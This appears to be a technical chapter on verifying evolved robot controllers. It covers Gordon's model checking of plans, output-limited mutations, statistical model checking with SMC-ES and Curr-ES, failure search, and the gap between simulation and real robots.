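Embodied evolution evolves controllers on physical robots while they operate. This avoids simulator errors, but the robot has to run each candidate to score it, so any damage the score penalises has already happened.

Accidents continue after evolution has found a safe controller, because the algorithm keeps mutating it. Lehman points out that a mutated version of a safe controller may be unsafe, and that in some robotics tasks most mutations ruin the behaviour. Suppose one in ten mutations makes the robot in the arena hit a wall. If the robot tries 80 mutated controllers per generation, it will collide about eight times per generation for as long as evolution continues. A heavier penalty for collisions stops the controllers that cause them from having offspring, but it doesn't prevent the collisions.

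A robot heavier than Khepera that evolves near people needs some way to reject dangerous candidates before it runs them.

### Checking a plan before the robot uses it

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Diana Gordon, 2000) presents such a method for robots and software agents whose plans are finite-state automata. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human. Gordon considers that law too general to implement directly, so she uses specific properties that a program can check.

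In her scheme, people write the initial plans or an evolutionary algorithm produces them in simulation. A model checker then tests the plans, and engineers repair any faults before release. After release, each robot keeps a single plan and mutates it one change at a time, and the checker tests every changed plan. If a plan violates a property, the checker's counterexample helps the robot choose a different change or repair the plan.

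Gordon's example is a planetary mission with two rovers and a lander. The far rover collects samples and delivers them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to the lander. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause. Each rover's plan has two states and the lander's has three. Each machine's next state depends on its own action and the actions it observes the others taking.

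The mission has to satisfy two properties. An invariance property forbids a combination of actions. Here, the intermediary rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting:

$$\Box\,\neg(\text{I-deliver}\wedge\text{L-transmit})$$

A response property requires one action to follow another eventually, which the symbol $\Diamond$ expresses. Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive:

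$$\Box\,(\text{F-deliver}\Rightarrow\Diamond\,\text{L-receive})$$

Both properties involve more than one machine, so the checker combines the three plans into a joint plan with up to $2\times2\times3=12$ states. To check the invariance property, it follows every transition from the starting states and looks for the forbidden combination. To check the response property, it looks for a loop that the machines could repeat forever after a delivery without the lander receiving anything. Gordon's checker confirmed that the original plans satisfy both properties. Checking larger plans soon takes a lot of computation, since three plans with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states.

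### Changes that need no recheck

Gordon proved that some changes to a plan can never break certain properties, so the robot can make them without rechecking those properties. The simplest is deleting a transition. A plan permits a set of endless action sequences, and a property holds if every sequence satisfies it. Deleting a transition, or narrowing the condition that triggers it, can only remove sequences, so the property still holds. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the lander can immediately drop "transmit" from its plan.

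If the original plan passed the check for a response property, a deletion cannot break that property by cutting the route from the trigger to the response. Any endless sequence that lacks the response after the deletion was already possible before it, so the original plan would have failed the check. This argument does not cover a robot that runs out of permitted actions, because it then has no endless sequence to examine. Gordon assumes that the learning algorithm avoids such dead ends by keeping a next state for every possible action.

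The table summarises her results. "One plan" means either a single robot's plan or a joint plan that all the machines share.

| Change | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Either property, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, narrow its condition or withdraw an action | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or to a loop back to that state | Preserved | Can fail | Can fail |
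| Add a transition, widen a condition, permit a new action or move a condition to a new transition leading elsewhere | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

Moving a condition within one plan preserves invariance properties because it doesn't let the robot reach any new state or take any new action. But it can change the order of actions, which matters for response properties. In one of Gordon's counterexamples, action $b$ takes a robot from state 1 to state 2, where action $e$ keeps it and action $a$ takes it to state 3. The plan satisfies the property that every $a$ is eventually followed by $d$. If a mutation makes $a$ keep the robot in state 2 instead, the robot can do $b,a,a,a,\dots$ forever without doing $d$.

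When each machine changes its own plan, even the invariance guarantee for such moves no longer holds. Suppose the far rover delivers to the intermediary rover while the lander is transmitting. Under the original plans, the intermediary rover then switches to its delivering state and the lander to its receiving state. If a mutation makes the lander stay in its transmitting state, then at the next step the intermediary rover can only deliver while the lander may transmit, which is the forbidden combination. This can happen even though the mutation added no new action to the lander's plan.

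### Rechecking only what changed

Gordon also developed faster ways to recheck the remaining changes. One algorithm updates only the parts of the joint plan that involve the changed state and action. It then restarts the search from the previously reached joint states that contain the changed state, and follows the changed action first, because the mutation cannot affect what happens only before that point.

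A still faster algorithm handles changes that widen the condition on a transition in one plan, so that the transition permits more actions. For an invariance property, it checks only whether the property forbids any of the new actions. For a response property, it rejects the change if any new action is a trigger. If every action previously permitted on that transition was a response, the new actions must be responses too, because the plan may have relied on that transition to supply a response. The algorithm never approves a change that breaks the response property, but it can reject harmless changes.

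Gordon tested the algorithms on randomly generated plans for three agents with 12 joint actions. Each average covers 30 runs, six for each of five properties, on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. These are the results for plans with 45 states per agent:

| Change | Property | Full check | Fastest recheck | Approximate speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one transition, separate plans | Invariance | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s | 230 times |
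| Any one transition, separate plans | Response | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | 8 times |
| Widened condition, joint plan | Invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | 100,000 times |
| Widened condition, joint plan | Response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | 480 million times |

The last figure is the half-billion-fold speedup that Gordon reports, but the full check did more work than the fast one. It found an average of 12,553 violations per run and started a further search for each, whereas the fast check only gave a yes or no. In the tests of single transitions, which produced no violations, a full response check took less than a second.

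Half of the fast check's 30 answers were also false alarms. Gordon argues that this matters little, because the robot can try many other changes in the time that one full check takes. A more thorough recheck gave no false alarms in these tests, but it took 2,424 seconds, which was not a statistically significant gain in speed over the full check.

The guarantee covers sequences of named actions in a finite model. "Deliver" is a single action, so the proof does not rule out the rover dropping a sample or driving into the lander during the handover. The model also assumes that the machines act in step and correctly observe one another's actions. The response property sets no deadline, so the lander would satisfy it even if it received the sample ten years later. To claim physical safety, engineers would also have to show that each action is safe wherever the plan permits it. They could not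 rely on an action's name, since the evolved "stop" behaviour made a Khepera spin on the spot.

### Finding out what is unsafe

Gordon's method relies on people to say which actions are forbidden. Lehman argues that some human contribution of this kind may be unavoidable, because learning what is unsafe seems to require at least one of the following:

- an accurate model of the world that reliably identifies catastrophes
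- labelled examples of every possible cause of danger
- experience under an overseer who prevents unsafe actions.

A world model lets the robot reject a candidate without running it, but its predictions can be wrong. Labelled examples can be incomplete, just as a list of penalties can. An overseer has to recognise danger in time, over thousands of trials.

Lehman suggests borrowing methods from reinforcement learning to reduce this burden. In one, a model learns from an overseer's interventions and then blocks unsafe actions itself, but it may miss a kind of danger that the overseer never had to stop. Another method stores catastrophic actions and replays them in training so that the robot learns to avoid them. This can prevent a repeat of an accident, but a robot that learns only from its own accidents must have each kind of accident once before it can learn to avoid it.

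A robot that doesn't know what is dangerous could avoid everything unfamiliar, but then it would not explore at all. A compromise is to allow only small departures from behaviour that has worked so far.

### Limiting how far a mutation changes behaviour

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, developed mutations that limit the change in a network's outputs. They record the inputs $X_i$ that the parent received during its evaluation and measure how differently the mutated network responds to them:

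$$\text{Divergence}=\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_k\big(f(X_i;w)_k-f(X_i;w+\delta)_k\big)^2$$

Here $f(X_i;w)_k$ is the parent's $k$th output for input $X_i$, $w$ is its list of weights, $\delta$ is the mutation and $I$ is the number of recorded inputs. Two methods scale the mutation without extra trials of the robot. One chooses a random direction for the mutation and adjusts its size until the divergence reaches a set target. The other estimates how sensitive the outputs are to each weight and divides that weight's random change by that estimate.

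In a test on a small recurrent network that solved a logic task, mutations scaled by sensitivity preserved significantly more of the network's performance than ordinary mutations did. The method also helped evolution train much larger networks, including some with a hundred layers that steered a simulated wheeled robot through a maze. "Safe" in the title means that a mutation is unlikely to ruin what the network already does, and the experiments did not measure accidents.

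The method's main weakness as a safety measure is that it uses only recorded inputs. Suppose one weight carries the signal from a robot's bumper, and the parent never touched anything during its evaluation. Changing that weight would have had almost no effect on the recorded outputs, so its measured sensitivity would be close to zero. Because the method divides by sensitivity, it would change this weight a lot. The mutation could therefore ruin the robot's response to a touch while leaving its recorded behaviour almost the same.

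A small average change can also be dangerous. For the robot on the track, mutating the controller from $-1.1x$ to $-0.9x$ produces a divergence of only about 0.013 over positions spread evenly between −1 and 1, but it makes the robot leave the safe set.

Smaller mutations may still prevent many accidents. If they reduced the share of dangerous mutations from one in ten to one in a thousand, the robot in the arena would average one collision every 12 or 13 generations instead of eight per generation. But it would still have about eight collisions over 100 generations.

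To guarantee that there are none, engineers need a limit on how much a mutation can change the command in any state, and a proof that still holds for changes up to that limit. The earlier certificate for the track robot, with the controller $u=-2x$, still worked when an unknown push of up to 0.05 acted on the robot. A mutation that changes the command by no more than 0.05 anywhere in the checked region has the same effect as such a push, so the same proof covers it. The controller's multiplier can therefore range from about −1.96 to −2.04.

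Engineers have to measure the limit on mutations from the original controller, because many small mutations could otherwise add up to a change far beyond it. A mutation that reaches the limit also leaves no margin for physical pushes on the robot.

### Recent work on updating robot controllers

Humanoid robots have too many states for Gordon's kind of search. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, instead protect a set of recorded successes. They start with a controller that already recovers from many pushes, leave it unchanged and add skills for some of the pushes that make it fail. The search for a skill resembles an evolution strategy. It runs for eight generations of eight candidates, and the best two guide each new generation.

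Each skill has an entry rule that determines when the skill takes over. The rule must stay inactive in every state the robot passed through during the protected runs. The system also replays those runs and accepts the skill only if the robot's movements are exactly the same.

Li and colleagues prove that adding a skill cannot change a recorded run if the skill's entry rule stays inactive throughout and the simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same state and command always lead to the same next state. The old and new controllers start in the same state and give the same command, so they reach the same next state. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

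The tests covered two motions on each of two simulated humanoid systems. Across 192 disturbances that the search had not used, the number of recoveries rose from 60 to 122, and the final controllers lost none of the original 60. Without the rule that protects recorded successes, the same skills recovered from 144 disturbances, but they failed on 11 that the version with the rule handled. Eight of the recorded successes that the rule protects also no longer finished. An engineer who compared only the totals would have chosen the version without the rule, even though it broke behaviour known to work.

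The proof covers only the recorded runs. In 12 other test conditions with one of the humanoids, the final controller recovered in two where the earlier controller had failed, and failed in one where the earlier controller had recovered. The method has not been tested on physical robots, where sensor and motor noise prevents a run from ever repeating exactly.

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a looser check on physical robots. The system retrains a robot's controller during use, then keeps the new version or returns to the old one depending on how the new one performs. On one task, it adopted an update that raised success from 35% to 70% in 20 separate tests. On another, it rejected the update and success stayed at 40%. On a third, the system did not retrain the controller, and success was also 40%. When the researchers forced an update on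 that task and skipped the check, success was 20%.

These figures measure whether the robot completed its task, not whether it did so safely. The system also decided on adoption using a window of only ten trials, which would be too few to rule out frequent accidents even if it had counted accidents.

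## Statistical testing of evolved controllers

Ten trials can't rule out frequent accidents. Engineers can calculate how many trials would, provided that the controller is finished and they draw each test scenario independently from a stated distribution. They run the controller once in each scenario and count any breach of the safety property as a failure.

A controller that fails with probability $p$ completes $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is above some limit $\varepsilon$, the chance of a clean record is below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The engineers want that chance to be no more than a small number $\delta$, so they need

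$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\delta,\quad\text{which means}\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The confidence is $1-\delta$. Bounding the failure probability at 1% with 99% confidence means setting both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.01. The formula then gives 458.2, so the controller must complete 459 runs without a failure.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure probability from tests already run. After 100 runs without a failure, the limit at 95% confidence is $1-0.05^{1/100}$, or about 3%.

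| Limit on failure probability | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 1.5 times as many runs, but making the limit on the failure rate ten times stricter takes about ten times as many.

A controller that passes a test at 99% confidence can have much less than a 99% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose evolution has produced 1,000 controllers, of which ten never fail and 990 fail in just over 1% of runs. All ten good controllers pass a test of 459 runs, but so do about ten of the bad ones. About half of the controllers that pass are bad, even though the test rejects 99% of bad controllers.

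The engineers also have to set the rules before they start. A plan that allows one failure needs 662 runs for the same 1% limit and 99% confidence. If they plan for 459 clean runs, see one failure and only then extend the test to 662 runs, a bad controller has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

### Hours of operation

For a robot that works continuously, a limit on failures per hour is more useful than one on failures per run. If failures occur at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the engineers need

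$$T\ge\frac{-\ln\delta}{\lambda}$$

To show with 99% confidence that a robot fails no more than once per million hours, testers need about 4.6 million hours of operation without a failure. One robot would take 525 years, and 1,000 robots would take a little over six months. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so testing new robots for six months gives no evidence about a part that wears out after two years. Changing the controller during the test restarts the count.

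Simulation is much quicker. A thousand processor cores, each simulating the robot at 100 times real speed, would finish in about 46 hours. The limit would then apply to the simulated robot.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking combines this kind of calculation with a formally stated property and a simulator. A program simulates random scenarios and checks each run against the property until it has enough evidence. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (Legay, 2011) describes the technique as a trade-off between testing and formal verification. It takes far less time and memory than an exhaustive check and needs only a model that can be simulated, but it never gives 100% confidence.

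The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how complicated the controller is. A set of 459 runs without a failure supports the same limit on the failure probability for a short formula as for a recurrent network with a million weights. The exact tools in the 2026 verification competition handled at most 12 state variables. By contrast, *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a control system for an industrial model with 1,276 equations, 152 continuous state variables and 38 discrete ones. Finding designs with a statistical guarantee took a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

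Test runs can be useful without giving this kind of guarantee. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) evaluated a controller for a racing game on 100 recorded runs, then changed its reward and retrained it. They measured by how much each run satisfied or broke a rule, which distinguishes slight breaches from serious ones, unlike a count of failures. Across six rules for the game and a mobile robot, retraining raised the compliance rate by 43.8% on average. But all 100 racing runs used the same track and conditions, and differed only because the controller chose its actions partly at random. Even if no run had failed, the results would have supported an upper bound of about 3% on the failure probability, and only for that track.

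### Evolving until the test passes

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) puts a statistical model checker inside an evolutionary loop, using the checking procedure from Esposito and colleagues. The algorithm, also called SMC-ES, first evolves a neural network on a small set of scenarios. Once the network is safe in all of them, the checker tests it in new random ones. If the network fails in one, the algorithm adds that scenario to the training set and resumes evolution. The cycle resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, with random sampling in place of a solver.

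SMC-ES, with both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set to 1%, produced networks that passed in all 12 simulated tasks, with and without added noise. The tasks included walking with a humanoid body and running under a speed limit that conflicted with the reward for speed. A run counted as a failure if the robot broke a safety rule or earned less than a stated minimum reward, so the 1% limit covers both kinds of failure together.

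Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 pretrained networks from a public collection, checking only whether they avoided unsafe states such as falling over. Nineteen failed, including one of the three trained with augmented random search, a simple evolution strategy. Using an evolution strategy therefore did not guarantee that a network would pass.

The test supports 99% confidence that the humanoid fails in no more than 1% of scenarios from the simulated distribution. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state". Reaching even this result took 16.6 hours on as many as 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one. Published reinforcement learning methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

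### Enlarging the region that passes

In August 2026, Riccardo Curcio and two researchers at the Technical University of Munich extended SMC-ES to search for the largest set of starting states from which a network could pass. Curcio and colleagues call this method Curr-ES. It works as follows:

1. The engineers approximate the robot with a linear model. From this they calculate a simple linear controller and an ellipsoid of starting states from which that controller keeps the model within its safety limits.
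2. The algorithm samples starting states from the ellipsoid, picks a representative few and pairs each with a random sequence of disturbances. These are the first training scenarios.
3. An evolution strategy makes pairs of networks by adding random changes to the current weights and subtracting the same changes. It simulates both in the scenarios where the current network does worst, and moves the weights towards the better scorers.
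4. When the network is safe in every training scenario, the checker tests it in new random scenarios from the whole ellipsoid. Failures join the training set, and the algorithm retrains the network and restarts the test from scratch.
5. After a pass, the algorithm lengthens the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the process. If it can't find a network that passes, it returns to the last one that did and stops enlarging that axis. It finishes when it can't enlarge any axis further.

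The score in step 3 is

$$h=J-\sum_{k}\left(\lambda_k C_k+\frac{\mu_k}{2}C_k^2\right)$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $C_k$ is essentially the average violation of safety limit $k$, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weights $\lambda_k$ and $\mu_k$ as it goes. Reward can still offset a violation in this score, as with any penalty. The test in step 4 allows no such exchange, because a single violation makes a run a failure.

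Curcio and colleagues tried the method on two machines. The first, cartpole, is a cart on a short rail that has to balance a pole while moving to a commanded position. The cart had to stay within 35 cm of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians (46 degrees) of upright. The second was a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to fly to a point and hover.

They evolved one network without noise and another, Curr-ES-R, with random errors in its sensor readings and motor commands. They compared both with networks trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Three of the SAC versions had extra help with safety: a reward for stability, a penalty for unsafe behaviour, or a linear controller whose commands the network only corrected. The table gives the failure rates in simulation, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ again at 1%:

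| Controller | Cartpole, original region | Cartpole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES and Curr-ES-R | 0%, passed | 0%, passed | 0%, passed | 0%, passed |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with stability reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with safety penalty | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC with linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

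This is good evidence that the whole procedure works in simulation, but it doesn't show that evolution is better than reinforcement learning. Curr-ES retrained its networks on the failures the checker found, and SAC did not. Curr-ES also used up to 1,000 processor cores for 14 hours on the quadrotor (32 hours with noise), while SAC used one core for about ten hours.

### What the larger regions mean

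The enlarged regions were 6.14 times the size of the original for Cartpole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. Much of the difference comes from the number of dimensions, because the search maximises volume and Cartpole has four state variables while the quadrotor has 12. Since $6.14^{1/4}$ and $224.04^{1/12}$ are both about 1.57, the average axis grew by about 57% in each case.

The original and enlarged regions also have different kinds of guarantee. For the original region, a mathematical proof shows that the linear controller keeps the linear model within its limits indefinitely from every starting state. For the enlarged region, the test shows with 99% confidence that the network fails from at most 1% of starting states within a fixed time in a nonlinear simulation.

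A network could meet the 1% limit for the enlarged region and still fail from every start in the quadrotor's original region, because the original region makes up only about 0.45% of the enlarged one. The separate clean test on the original region makes such failure very unlikely here.

Sampling evenly from a 12-dimensional ellipsoid also puts most starts near its edge. An ellipsoid half as long in every direction has 1/4,096 of the volume, so 1,000 random starts would probably include none that close to the centre. Starting near the edge is a demanding test, and successful runs should pass through the centre. But these starts don't represent typical flight if the quadrotor mostly hovers near its target.

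### Trials on the physical machines

Curcio and colleagues then ran the two evolved networks and the certified linear controller on a real cart and a real quadrotor, with no further training. In some trials they also pointed a powerful fan at the machine. The table shows how many control steps the cart took to settle, out of 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds:

| Starting distance | Fan | Certified linear controller | Curr-ES | Curr-ES-R |
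|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | Off | 953 | 770 | 58 |
| 0.20 m | Off | 1,000 | 699 | 72 |
| 0.28 m | Off | 967 | 941 | 85 |
| 0.10 m | On | 922 | 910 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | On | 969 | 948 | 86 |
| 0.28 m | On | 118 | 1,000 | 62 |

The network evolved with noise settled in under two seconds in every trial. The network evolved without noise did only slightly better than the linear controller in most trials and much worse in the last. Both networks had passed the simulated tests, so passing did not predict this difference. The figures measure how well the controllers settled, not how often they broke a safety limit.

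The quadrotor flew between a series of points in a cage measuring 4 by 4 by 2.5 metres. With the fan off, the linear controller was slower than the two networks. With the fan on, it failed, while both networks completed the course. Its certificate was still valid for the linear model, but the quadrotor behaved differently from that model in moving air. The networks' successful flights around one course don't establish their failure rate.

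Networks from the first stage of Curr-ES, which had passed only on the original region, transferred less well. Neither of the quadrotor's first-stage networks completed the course in a second, more detailed simulator, and the one evolved with noise crashed, although both had passed a test with a 1% limit in the first simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to a real machine, and they propose its size as a measure of readiness. But the final networks had also received much more training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the region from that of the training.

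### Very small networks

A further study in October 2026, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, used the same procedure to find out how small the networks could be. Each had two hidden layers, with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons per layer. The experimenters trained one network of each size in four ways, to make either 50 or 100 decisions per second. The table shows how many of the five sizes passed:

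| Task | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with linear controller | Evolution strategy | Evolution strategy with linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 50 per second | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cartpole, 100 per second | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 50 per second | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 per second | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The test for the reinforcement learning networks was easier because it covered only safety in the original region. The three evolved networks that failed were the two smallest quadrotor networks at 50 decisions per second and the smallest at 100. Among the quadrotor networks that passed, larger ones tended to have smaller verified regions. The study's explanation is that an evolution strategy has difficulty finding a good direction when it has many weights to adjust.

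The networks need only 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory. On a small microcontroller, each decision took at most 0.26 milliseconds, which left the chip idle over 97% of the time. Small controllers can therefore pass a statistical test, and their size also makes it easier to verify single decisions exactly.

The ranking of the two evolved types reversed on the physical machines. The experimenters tested the best-scoring verified network of each type. The networks evolved without a linear controller stabilised the cart from 28 cm away and flew the quadrotor around its course. Those that corrected a linear controller made the cart oscillate and crashed the quadrotor at both decision rates, although every network of that type had passed in simulation.

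*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* attributes the crashes to the linear controller, which relied on a poor model of the real quadrotor. In a simulator that matched the model more closely, the type that crashed had performed better than the other. It also had larger verified regions on average, so the crashes are evidence against using region size to measure readiness.

### Repeated rounds of testing

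SMC-ES and its successors test a network, retrain it on the failures and test it again, perhaps many times. SMC-ES and Curr-ES draw new random scenarios in each round, so each test is valid for the network being tested, even if that network was trained on earlier failures.

Even with fresh scenarios, repeated attempts raise the chance of accepting a bad network. By the union bound, this chance is at most $K\delta$ over $K$ rounds, or 10% for ten rounds with $\delta=0.01$. Curr-ES adds rounds each time it enlarges the region, and it keeps enlarging the region until it can no longer pass, so the final region is close to the limit of what the network can do.

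The correctness proof in the SMC-ES paper uses the same $\delta$ in every round and doesn't add up the chances of error across rounds, so it is incomplete as a general proof of 99% confidence for the whole procedure. Correcting this takes relatively few extra runs, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. For ten rounds, the engineers can use $\delta=0.001$ in each, which raises the requirement from 459 clean runs to 688. If they don't know how many rounds there will be, they can use $\delta/(i(i+1))$ in round $i$, because these values add up to no more than $\delta$ however many rounds there are.

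The published results may be sound anyway. Curcio and colleagues report in the SMC-ES paper that a network had to complete well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios to pass. A network that fails in 1% of scenarios has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 in a row. Even after 200 rounds of testing, the chance of accepting such a network would be below 1%.

### Other conditions, longer runs and changed networks

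The limit applies only to the scenario distribution used in the test. Suppose the robot in the arena always crashes when it starts in a dark corner, and only then, and 0.5% of the test starts are there. Its failure probability is 0.5%, within a limit of 1%. If its owner puts the charger in that corner and half of its journeys start there, its failure probability rises to 50%.

Engineers can allow for some change of this kind. If no scenario is more than $c$ times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure probability in use is at most $c\varepsilon$. Tripling the likelihood of some scenarios can therefore raise a 1% limit to 3% at most. In the example, $c$ is 100, so the limit becomes 100% and is useless to the owner. The formula also gives no limit for a scenario that the test could not have drawn, such as a person walking into the arena.

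A test of ten-second runs covers only the first ten seconds after each start. The engineers can't join such runs together to cover an hour, because a robot running continuously begins each ten-second period where the last one ended, not from a random start. Even if every period did begin from a random start, a 1% limit on failures would still allow an average of up to 3.6 failures over the 360 periods in an hour.

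The result also applies only to the exact network tested. Engineers often shrink a network after training, by removing connections or rounding its weights, so that it fits on a small chip. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* warns that shrinking the network invalidates the statistical guarantee, and gives this as a reason to evolve small networks from the start.

### Searching for failures

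Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose the robot in the arena collides only if it starts on one particular square centimetre of a square metre of floor, facing within a particular 3.6-degree range. The chance of drawing such a start is one in a million, so 459 random runs have a 0.05% chance of including one.

An evolutionary algorithm can also search for collisions directly. It evolves scenarios instead of controllers, each consisting of a starting position and a heading, and a scenario scores well if the robot passes close to a wall. The algorithm generates new scenarios by varying the near misses, and some of these may produce a collision. This works if the gap between the robot and the wall shrinks steadily as the starting position approaches one that leads to a collision. If the robot stays well clear of the walls from every other starting position, there are no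 near misses to guide the search, and it does no better than chance.

One collision disproves the claim that a robot never collides, but not the claim that it collides in at most 1% of runs, since a robot that fails once in a million runs is well within that limit. The number of collisions found also can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the search breeds dangerous scenarios. If 300 of the last 1,000 scenarios end in a collision, it doesn't follow that the robot crashes 30% of the time.

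An evolutionary search that finds no failures does not give a failure probability. The formula for clean runs requires independent draws from the scenario distribution, but each scenario in an evolutionary search depends on earlier ones. A search might try 10,000 scenarios in one corner of the arena and never test the corner where the robot crashes. A long search is still some evidence of safety if the method has found faults in similar controllers, but converting that evidence into a failure rate requires further assumptions.

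SMC-ES and Curr-ES get their counterexamples from random sampling, so one-in-a-million failures will rarely reach the training set. Engineers could add failures found by an evolutionary search to the set without weakening the guarantee, as long as the final test used fresh random scenarios.

Evolution can also search for properties instead of scenarios. Marple, an evolutionary tool published in 2010, searches engineers' diagrams of a software system's design for unstated behaviour. Each candidate is a temporal logic formula, and the tool favours formulas that are true of the design and cover different parts of its possible states. Engineers then decide whether they want each behaviour. For a robot, such a formula might show that the motors can run after someone has pressed the stop button, even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

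Marple found unwanted behaviour in designs for a robot navigation system and a car's door locks. People produced those designs, so the tool would need a comparable model of an evolved controller before it could examine one. Random testing can count only the failures that someone has defined, and Marple addresses this gap. But it can miss properties, just as a search for collisions can miss scenarios.

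## Evidence from physical robots

Engineers can run thousands of simulated tests, but these all rest on the same assumptions about the robot. Trials on the physical robot check those assumptions. Engineers usually do only a few, so it helps to know beforehand where a simulator is likely to be wrong.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the difference between a controller's average score in simulation and on the robot the performance gap:

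$$G_{\text{perf}}=\left|J_{\text{sim}}-J_{\text{real}}\right|$$

A safety result from simulation may not hold in reality, even when the performance gap is small. If the robot in the arena covers 12 metres with no collisions in simulation and 12 metres with eight collisions in reality, the performance gap, measured by distance, is zero.

### Causes of the reality gap

Aljalbout and colleagues list many places where simulators simplify. These matter most here:

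| Part of the system | Usual simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Random errors of a fixed size | Errors depend on distance, lighting and surface, and persist from one reading to the next |
| Motors | The commanded force arrives at once | Motors lag, ignore very small commands and weaken as the battery drains |
| Contact | Rigid bodies touch at points, with simple friction | Materials deform, stick and slip |
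| Timing | Messages arrive promptly | Messages arrive late or not at all |
| People | Simple agents follow set patterns | People react in varied and sometimes irrational ways |

The robot on the straight track shows how much timing can matter. Its velocity is $x+u$, and the controller $u=-2x$ has a valid proof of safety. Suppose the command depends on a position that the sensor measured $\tau$ seconds earlier:

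$$x'(t)=x(t)-2x(t-\tau)$$

With a short delay $\tau$, the robot still settles at the centre. Once $\tau$ exceeds $\pi/(3\sqrt3)$, or about 0.6 seconds, the same controller makes the robot swing further and further from side to side until it leaves the safe set. The proof does not rule this out because its model had no delay.

Safety mechanisms can also widen the gap between simulation and reality. Real robots often have virtual walls, or routines that stop them when communication fails, and simulations usually leave these out. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller may not react properly to a mechanism that was absent from its training.

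### Too little noise and too much

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how the amount of simulated noise affects how well controllers transfer to the real robot. They built a detailed simulation of the Khepera robot, fitted its equations to measurements, and evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving to a lamp.

The simulation had no noise, the amount they had measured on the robot, or twice that amount. With five evolutionary runs for each task and noise level, there were 30 runs in all. They then loaded the networks onto the real robot and gave marks out of ten for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The table shows the average marks:

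| Simulated noise | Avoiding obstacles | Driving to the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise scored best on both tasks, although the experimenters assigned the scores themselves and did only five runs per cell. The individual failures are more informative than the averages.

One network that evolved without noise drove round the simulated room for ever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it couldn't settle into this route. The network also couldn't detect obstacles on one side. This had done no harm on the simulated circuit, but the real robot hit obstacles.

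A network that evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. When the robot faced the lamp, the light barely reached the two sensors the network used, and neither reading was high enough to drive the robot forwards. In simulation, the extra noise now and then raised both readings at once, and the robot advanced. This rarely happened on the real robot, which jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away into the rear wall. Evolution can come to depend on exaggerated noise, so exaggerating it is not automatically the cautious choice.

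### Minimal simulations

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, traced the second kind of failure to the fact that the extra noise was present in every trial, so a controller could rely on it. His remedy was to vary the simulation *between* trials. The designer first chooses a few interactions between robot and surroundings that are enough for the task, and models them roughly. Everything else in the simulation is an artefact that need not exist in reality. Two rules then apply:

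- Vary the artefacts so widely from trial to trial that a controller can score well every time only by ignoring them.
- Vary the chosen interactions slightly from trial to trial, by enough to cover the simulator's likely errors.

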